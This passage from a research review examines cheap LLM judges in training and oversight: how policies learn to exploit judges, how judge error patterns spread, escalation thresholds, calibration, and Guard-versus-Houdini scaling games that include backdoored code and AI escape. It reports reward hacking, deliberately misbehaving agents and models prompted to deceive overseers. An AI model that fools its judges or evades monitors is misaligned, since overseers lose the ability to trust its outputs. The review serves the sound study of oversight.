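Every judge accepted more answers after training, but none made the policy noticeably more accurate. This policy stayed at about 32% when trained with the answer key instead of a judge, so the judges caused the large falls. The larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 points with the answer key but had no detectable gain with any judge. Within each family the larger judge was harder to fool, but the three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters differed widely in how easily they were fooled.

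In one case, the Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted a solution that set out every step correctly but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. A judge that could redo the sum before giving its verdict would probably have caught this, but Wang didn't test judges that reason. The study is also small, with two to four runs for most combinations, and an AI model carried out the computations and wrote the paper under Wang's direction.

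Liu and colleagues varied the judge's thinking in their reinforcement learning experiments. The tasks were general requests with no checkable answers, so the researchers treated the judgments of a large model, gpt-oss-120B, as ground truth. This model labelled the training data for the smaller judges and later assessed the policies trained with those judges.

When the small judges scored answers without reasoning, every policy ended up with high scores from its own judge while its scores from the large model fell. Increasing the judge's size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters only delayed this. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first, the large model's scores kept rising. Three versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 reasoning tokens, and the policies did better the more their judge wrote.

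This is the most direct evidence that a judge's thinking budget can matter in training, but two findings limit it. First, the reasoning judges helped only if they had first learned to imitate the large model's reasoning. Those that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone were exploited much like the judges that didn't reason. Second, the policies' high scores partly overstated their quality, because their outputs also deceived the large model, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against such outputs. Longer reasoning had apparently made the small judge more like the large one, including in its weaknesses.

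### What a student takes from its judge

Yue and Vance (2026, *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*) studied which parts of a judge's behaviour carry over to questions that the policy in training, often called the *student*, has never practised. In 814 training runs, they taught Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one earned nothing and "I don't know" earned half a point, so answering scored better on average only when the student was likely to be right.

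The graders included the answer key, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and small judges (roughly 8 to 13 billion parameters) that saw no reference answer. At their normal settings, the small judges accepted so many wrong answers that students hardly learned to abstain. The researchers therefore also used a stricter setting, in which these judges accepted only answers they rated as very probably correct.

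Very little of a grader's knowledge about individual answers carried over to new questions. For comparison, the untrained student answered each question 32 times and abstained where its answers agreed least. On a scale of 100, students trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline, and those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it. The grader's knowledge corrected about one new answer in a hundred. A grader can only reward answers that the student already gives, and it isn't available when the student answers new questions.

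Training had a much wider effect when the judge rejected correct answers across a whole kind of question. One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic. It rejected "Rome" despite rating it 96% likely to be correct, because at this setting it accepted only answers rated above 98%. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 former states that were not in the training data. Afterwards it refused to name 98% of them, though it still named nearly all the capitals of present-day countries.

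To confirm the cause, the researchers took a more lenient judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers. Llama refused to name 5% of the unseen capitals when all twelve were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", models trained on the strict judges' verdicts gave the right capital about 95% of the time, so they hadn't forgotten the capitals.

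Ordinary monitoring would have missed the loss, because the judges changed which questions the students refused while the total stayed about the same. Students of the strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for students of equally strict graders that rejected answers at random.

A vote among five judges didn't prevent the loss either. The panel was better than any of its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, yet it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and its students refused 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. (A more lenient panel would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, but the researchers didn't train with one.)

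Yue and Vance also planted errors and measured how much of each error's effect on the training questions carried over to new questions.

| Grader's error | Effect carried over to new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers chosen by an arbitrary code | 1% |
| Rejects right answers to an arbitrary half of each kind of question | 4% |
| Accepts the wrong answers that one particular judge accepts | 9% |
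| Rejects the right answers that a strict judge rejects | 17–27% |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejects most right answers to certain kinds of question | 77–87% |

An evaluator's error spreads to other questions if the student can predict from the question or the form of its own answer when the error will occur. If it can't, it can only memorise the verdict for that one question.

The setting is narrow. The questions were short and factual, the students were small, and the reward for abstaining gave them an easy way to avoid a doubtful category. The training also penalised students for moving far from their original behaviour. Both lost categories came from the same set of questions. In a first look at a different task, refusing harmful requests, the judges' mistakes didn't cluster by category.

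### Which errors extra thinking would have to remove

Yue and Vance's small judges gave one-word verdicts, so we can only infer from their results how extra thinking would affect training. It should help most when it removes errors that share a pattern. It should help less when it only removes scattered noise, because a student learns from hundreds of questions and scattered errors partly cancel out across them, as they do in a vote. Collecting nine verdicts per answer would then mostly repeat what training already does. Longer reasoning would help more if it led the judge to work out that "Rome" is right whether or not the state still exists.

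However, the judge would have to correct most of the pattern. Students lost at most 12% of the former-state capitals when their judge rejected two or fewer of the twelve answers, and between 5% and 65% when it rejected four to six. If thinking led a judge to accept five of eleven answers it had previously rejected, much of the loss might therefore remain. Thinking might also create a new pattern, for example if longer reasoning led the judge to find more faults in long answers.

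Errors do harm even when they are scattered. On one question set, the answer key wrongly rejected 37% to 39% of right answers because it accepted only certain wordings. These rejections were spread across all kinds of question, and four of the six Qwen runs ended with a student that answered "I don't know" to every question.

Noise also matters more in selection than in training, because a lucky score can decide which candidate is chosen, and no later step averages out the luck. Voting over repeated verdicts should therefore help more, for the same spending, in best-of-*k* selection than in training.

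### When the student outperforms its supervisor

A model trained on imperfect labels can outperform the labeller. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. The larger model usually became more accurate than the small one.

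They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student trained on weak labels − supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. In the best-known result, GPT-4 learned language tasks from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 and came close to the level of GPT-3.5, but only when training also encouraged it to keep its own confident answers when the labels disagreed. Results were much worse for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, which is a judge's job. Plain training recovered only about a tenth of the gap on that task.

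The likely explanation is that a large model has already learned most of what the task requires, and the labels only show it which task to do. If the supervisor is wrong on a random fifth of examples, no simple rule predicts the errors, so the easiest rule for the student to learn is the correct one. If the supervisor is instead wrong about every contract with a foreign party, the student can learn that pattern of errors just as easily.

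Later experiments support both halves of this account. Goel and colleagues found that students gain more when they and their supervisors know different things. Yue and Vance rewarded students for giving the answer that appeared in at least 20 of 32 attempts they made before training, and for abstaining when there was no such answer. Although this reward used no outside knowledge, these students scored on average within 0.2 points of those trained with the answer key. They did 3.4 points worse in one of the six combinations of student and question set, where the student was overconfident before training.

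But on the former-state capitals, the student copied its supervisor's mistake and exaggerated it. Llama refused 95% even of those that its strict judge would have accepted. The judge was about as large as the student, so this didn't test a weak supervisor with a much stronger student. A stronger student might keep its own answers, or it might learn the pattern in the judge's errors faster.

Burns and colleagues raised a similar objection themselves. Future models will have read so much human writing that they may easily predict, and so imitate, human mistakes. They also pointed out that the training data for their student models probably included examples of people performing similar tasks. Weak labels may have more trouble bringing out knowledge that no person has written down.

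Their labels were also fixed before the student's training began. In reinforcement learning, the student writes the answers that the judge grades, so it can discover grading mistakes that no fixed set of examples would contain. Wang's policies, or at least the larger model, could have learned what the answer key would teach, but they learned to satisfy the judge instead.

Calculating the share of the gap recovered requires knowing how well the student would have done with correct labels. Researchers can find this out for tasks they have already solved, but a developer with only the weak supervisor can't, and would need another way to tell whether the student had learned the task or the supervisor's mistakes.

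## Using cheap evaluators in an oversight plan

A developer with a weak judge can usually also pay experts to check some, but not all, of a policy's answers. The judge then only has to settle the easy cases correctly and pass the others to the experts.

### What a weak judge can do

A cheap judge can grade answers during training, or screen a deployed model's outputs and block those that look wrong or dangerous. It can also select which outputs an expert reviews. A pattern of mistakes in training can change how the model answers new questions, while a mistake in screening affects a single output. If the judge wrongly leaves an output out of the expert's review, probably nobody will check it.

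*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses several weak overseers to restrain a stronger agent. Each overseer scores the agent's possible actions and a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing. The system penalizes an action if its scores differ a lot from those of the cautious option. It raises the penalty after a harmful outcome and lowers it slightly after a harmless one. In tests, this kept the rate of harm close to a chosen target, even when the agent deliberately misbehaved on programming tasks. The overseers didn't need to understand the agent's whole plan. But the system can only respond to harm that somebody notices, and a target rate makes little sense for harm that must never happen.

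If the weak judge makes too many mistakes, giving it extra thinking is appealing because the developer can keep a model they already trust. Switching to a stronger judge would mean giving up the older model's track record and relative simplicity, which were the reasons for trusting it. A more capable judge might also share more of the policy's blind spots.

### Accept, reject or escalate

In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) work out when to send an answer scored by a cheap judge to a more expensive and reliable check, such as a human expert. The judge gives each answer a score *w* between 0 and 1. If the judge is *calibrated*, this score is the probability that the answer is correct, so 80% of the answers that score 0.8 are correct.

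Let an expert check cost 1 unit, accepting a wrong answer *a* units and rejecting a correct answer *b* units. The expected cost is

- *a*(1 − *w*) for accepting the answer;
- *bw* for rejecting it;
- 1 for escalating it to the expert, whose verdict is final.

The cheapest rule is to reject answers that score below 1/*b*, accept those above 1 − 1/*a*, and escalate the rest. (If 1/*b* is higher than 1 − 1/*a*, expert checks aren't worth their cost.) The acceptance threshold controls *type I errors* (wrong answers accepted without an expert check), and the rejection threshold controls *type II errors* (correct answers rejected without one).

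Suppose an expert check costs $50, releasing a wrong answer costs $1,000 and discarding a correct one costs $200. Then *a* is 20 and *b* is 4, so the developer should accept answers scored above 0.95 and reject those scored below 0.25. All figures in this example are invented and exclude the cost of running the judge. The policy writes 1,000 answers, 800 of them correct, and a calibrated judge scores them as follows.

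| Judge's score | Answers | Correct answers | Action | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 594 | Accept | 6 × $1,000 = $6,000 |
| 0.65 | 300 | 195 | Escalate | 300 × $50 = $15,000 |
| 0.11 | 100 | 11 | Reject | 11 × $200 = $2,200 |

The total cost is $23,200, compared with $50,000 if the expert checked everything. Only 3% of the wrong answers get through, and the developer loses 1.4% of the correct ones.

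A judge that gives every answer a score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, because 80% of the answers are correct, but it can't tell correct answers from wrong ones. Every score falls between the two thresholds, so the expert still has to check all 1,000 answers. To be useful, a judge also needs *sharpness*, meaning that its scores are often close to 0 or 1.

Kiyani and colleagues found that the judge's scores were less sharp, meaning closer to 0.5, on harder problems. Their average distance from 0.5, which can be at most 0.5, was 0.467 on easy competition mathematics and 0.358 on the hardest problems. Escalation therefore saved fewer expensive checks on the hardest problems. It reached 60% accuracy with an average of 2 checks per problem, while checking every answer reached 63.5% with 2.8. On small sudokus, where the judge scored each proposed digit, escalation used 46% fewer expensive checks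 than checking every digit and solved 43.1% of the puzzles instead of 44.2%. The cheap judge alone solved 33.6%.

### What extra thinking does to the uncertain cases

In the example, the judge sends 300 answers to the expert. Suppose 200 of them depend on calculations that the judge could work through, and 100 depend on facts it doesn't have. In each group, 65% of the answers are correct.

With a larger thinking budget, the judge works through the calculations. It accepts 130 of the 200 answers, including one wrong answer, and rejects 70, including one correct answer. These two mistakes cost $1,200, while expert checks on all 200 would have cost $10,000. The total cost falls from $23,200 to $14,400, as long as the judge stays uncertain about the other 100 answers.

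But longer reasoning may make it more confident about those answers too. If it gives all 100 a score of 0.97, it accepts 35 more wrong answers that would otherwise have gone to the expert, who might have caught them, and the total rises to $44,400. Even if only 30 of the 100 cross the upper threshold, the extra thinking costs more on average than it saves.

Random checks can expose this problem, but slowly. The judge now accepts 830 answers, of which 42 are wrong, though its scores imply only about 10 errors. If the expert checks a random 5% of the accepted answers, they will find about two wrong ones, compared with the 0.5 expected from the scores. The developer would need several such batches to rule out chance.

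The practical version of Kiyani and colleagues' rule includes random checks and doesn't assume that the judge is calibrated. Whenever a thorough check finds a wrong answer above the upper threshold, the rule raises that threshold. Over a long enough run, both error rates stay close to chosen targets, regardless of the questions or the quality of the judge. This guarantee covers only the average over all questions. A system could meet a 5% target overall while accepting half of all wrong drug doses, if questions about drug doses were rare.

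### Are reasoning judges well calibrated?

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) is the closest test of how thinking affects calibration. It used 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors mark how confident they are in each finding. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to identify which of four confidence levels they had chosen, with thinking budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens.

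Accuracy was 41.7% without thinking, peaked at 45.0% with at most 192 thinking tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 and returned to 41.7% at the maximum budget. The test had only 300 statements, so some of this variation may be chance. As the model thought longer, it also overstated the experts' confidence more, by 6% with no thinking and by 21% with 384 tokens. On a second test, about how strong the evidence is that various substances cause cancer, the overstatement rose from 16% to 36% with 320 tokens.

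With a search tool, the same model chose the right level for 88.3% of the climate statements. This may not show that the model had been missing information about the evidence, because the reports print the confidence level right after each statement and the search may have found the answer itself. The test also measured how well the model estimated other people's confidence, which isn't the same as its confidence in its own verdicts. The result is still a reason for caution about questions that depend on knowing the evidence.

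Judges are also often overconfident in their verdicts. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, and GPT-4o mostly gave 90% to 100% confidence but were right much less often. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites research in which small models were overconfident on every kind of task, while larger ones were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. If that holds for judging, a small judge will escalate too few cases.

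*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena et al., 2025) compares ways of measuring the confidence of judges that reason before giving a verdict. A developer can ask the judge how sure it is, or collect ten verdicts and count how many agree. The researchers also trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate from the judge's internal activity whether its verdict is right. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, on a benchmark not used to train the probes.

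| Judge | Stated confidence | Agreement among ten verdicts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 18.8 | 19.3 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 10.7 | 27.6 | 5.9 |
| Llama 70B | 14.5 | 24.3 | 7.7 |
| Llama Scout 109B | 13.1 | 29.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.7 | 11.0 | 12.6 |

For most of these judges, agreement among ten verdicts was a worse guide than asking the judge how confident it was, even though it took about ten times as much computation. The probes were usually the best guide, but they tended to be too cautious, and on an easier benchmark they usually did worse than asking. Too much caution is safer than too little when deciding what to escalate, because it wastes the expert's time but doesn't let errors through. A probe requires access to the model's internals and a set of labelled verdicts. Radharapu and colleagues didn't vary how long the judges reasoned, so their results don't show whether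 longer reasoning makes calibration better or worse.

The developer may also learn more from confidence by tracking how it changes during the reasoning. Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, found that uniformly high confidence often indicated a wrong answer that the model hadn't questioned, so they prefer solutions in which the model starts out uncertain and ends up certain. They studied how to choose among a model's own solutions, but a developer could test the same signal on a judge's reasoning.

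A developer can also use human labels to set the confidence threshold instead of taking the judge's confidence at face value. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) did this with a chain of three judges, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which compared summaries of online posts. If a judge wasn't confident enough, it passed the comparison to the next one, and if GPT-4 wasn't confident enough either, the system gave no verdict. The target was to agree with people on at least 90% of the comparisons the system did judge.

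Thresholds set on 500 labelled comparisons met this target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials. The system gave a verdict on 55.7% of comparisons, and the two cheaper judges supplied more than half of those verdicts. When the researchers assumed GPT-4's confidence was accurate, GPT-4 judged 89.6% of comparisons but met the target in only 42% of trials. These models are now obsolete, but the method works with any judge. It guarantees agreement with people, so its verdicts can still be wrong when people are wrong.

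### Oversight games and the capability gap

How much worse does oversight get as the policy pulls ahead of its overseer? Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games between a *Guard*, which acts as the overseer, and a *Houdini*, which tries to defeat it. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a Guard with rating *E*<sub>G</sub> beats a Houdini with rating *E*<sub>H</sub> with probability

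1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>).

A player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. Each model has one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. The researchers compared both ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general capability | Estimated success with a 400-point general gap |
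|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | Both sides improve, the Guard faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing two debaters | The Guard improves, the debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Both sides improve, the Houdini faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | The Guard improves, the Houdini hardly does | 9.4% |

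The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks, since a judge that guessed would be right half the time. In all four games, the estimated success rate generally fell as the gap widened.

These estimates come from lines fitted to the ratings, and they allow for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Suppose the gap between the weakest and strongest models is 800 points, each point of general capability adds one point in the game, and the Guard has a 400-point advantage when the same model plays both roles. If the weakest model oversees the strongest directly, it succeeds 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time and all four succeed 33% of the time. With eight steps, the overall success rate falls to 27% because there are more steps that can fail. Without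 the Guard's advantage, direct oversight succeeds only 1% of the time, and adding steps lowers that further.

These percentages don't measure the chance that real oversight will succeed. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot, and many would have been obvious to a human. In Wargames, a model only had to describe an escape, and another model decided whether it had succeeded. Engels and colleagues note that they prompted the models to be deceptive, which may produce different behaviour than training would. They also note that errors in successive steps may not be independent in practice. They didn't test whether a Guard with more time to think could overcome a capability gap. The games are better evidence that the effect of a gap depends on the task than of how large that effect is.

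### Can a cheap judge keep up?

Some researchers expect judges that can use a lot of computation to keep up with the models they evaluate. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* reports that better judging improved the choice among several attempts at long tasks in areas including programming, robotics and medical decisions. These researchers think developers have only begun to use the computation available for judging, and that a weak judge can leave the cases it can't settle to an expert.

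Others expect the policy's growing ability to matter more. Their best evidence is that stronger policies' errors are harder to catch. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) provides evidence for both sides. One analysis used published verdicts by eight language-model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B. Each vote came from a randomly chosen judge, and the majority vote determined the final verdict.

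On GPQA's science questions, using nine votes instead of one reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. This made the system's choice among 64 answers correct 4.8 percentage points more often. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, nine votes raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. A third of the wrong answers had been accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Extra votes make accepted answers less reliable when they increase wrong acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones, as they did on MATH-500.

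Iyengar also found that a fixed set of programming tests wrongly passed 1.5% of the faulty programs by Vicuna-7B, an early chatbot, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. For judges that give scores, part of the problem may be easier to fix. With 16 of 19 scoring models, wrong answers by Llama-3.1-70B passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers by its 8-billion-parameter relative. When he reset the threshold so that 90% of each policy's correct answers passed, the stronger policy's wrong answers still passed more often with only 9 of the 19. The scoring models had generally given the stronger policy's answers higher scores, whether right or wrong. But he compared only two policies, both obsolete, and resetting a threshold can't help a judge whose scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

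A third group would keep the judge and the policy close in capability and improve both in small steps. The nested games support this where the overseer has an advantage at equal capability. Christiano similarly suggests that each version of a model could help check the next. The main objection is that a judge close to the policy is also new, so it lacks the track record that was the reason to use an older model. The developer has to rely on the previous judge's approval instead, and a mistake that all the models share could pass through every step. The developer would also have to hold back a much stronger policy until a trusted judge is close enough in capability to oversee it.

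The first view is most convincing when the work divides into checks the judge can carry out, and the second when the verdict needs knowledge the judge lacks. Small steps would help in either case, but only if the developer can verify each step before taking the next.

### What to measure before relying on a judge

A developer should test the judge on expert-labelled answers from the current policy, separately for each important subject. The most useful number for an escalation rule is the share of wrong answers that score above the acceptance threshold, which the developer can measure at a small and a large thinking budget. If the larger budget leaves fewer uncertain cases without raising this share, the extra thinking is helping. If it leaves fewer uncertain cases but raises the share, the judge is becoming confidently wrong.

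To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of accepted answers are wrong, an expert has to check about 60 of them at random and find no errors. For a limit of 1%, the expert has to check about 300. Testing several thresholds on the same labels and reporting only the best one would make the result too optimistic.

The whole arrangement is also worth testing, because even a decent judge can make results worse if it is used in the wrong place. In one of Iyengar's tests, a coding agent made a single attempt at each software problem and solved 32.5% of them. After a judge filtered the attempts, only 25.1% counted as solved, because the judge rejected some correct ones and there were no other attempts to replace them. Across several tasks, he used a small labelled trial to choose how many answers to generate and how strictly to judge them. The best version of this method came within a point of the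 best possible choice in every setting, while every fixed rule he tried, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short of it in some setting.

The developer has to repeat these measurements for each new policy and during training. Random samples will also miss rare failures. If a dangerous kind of error appears in one answer in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none. Experts can write examples of such errors to test the judge, but the judge may catch those and still miss the ones the policy produces.
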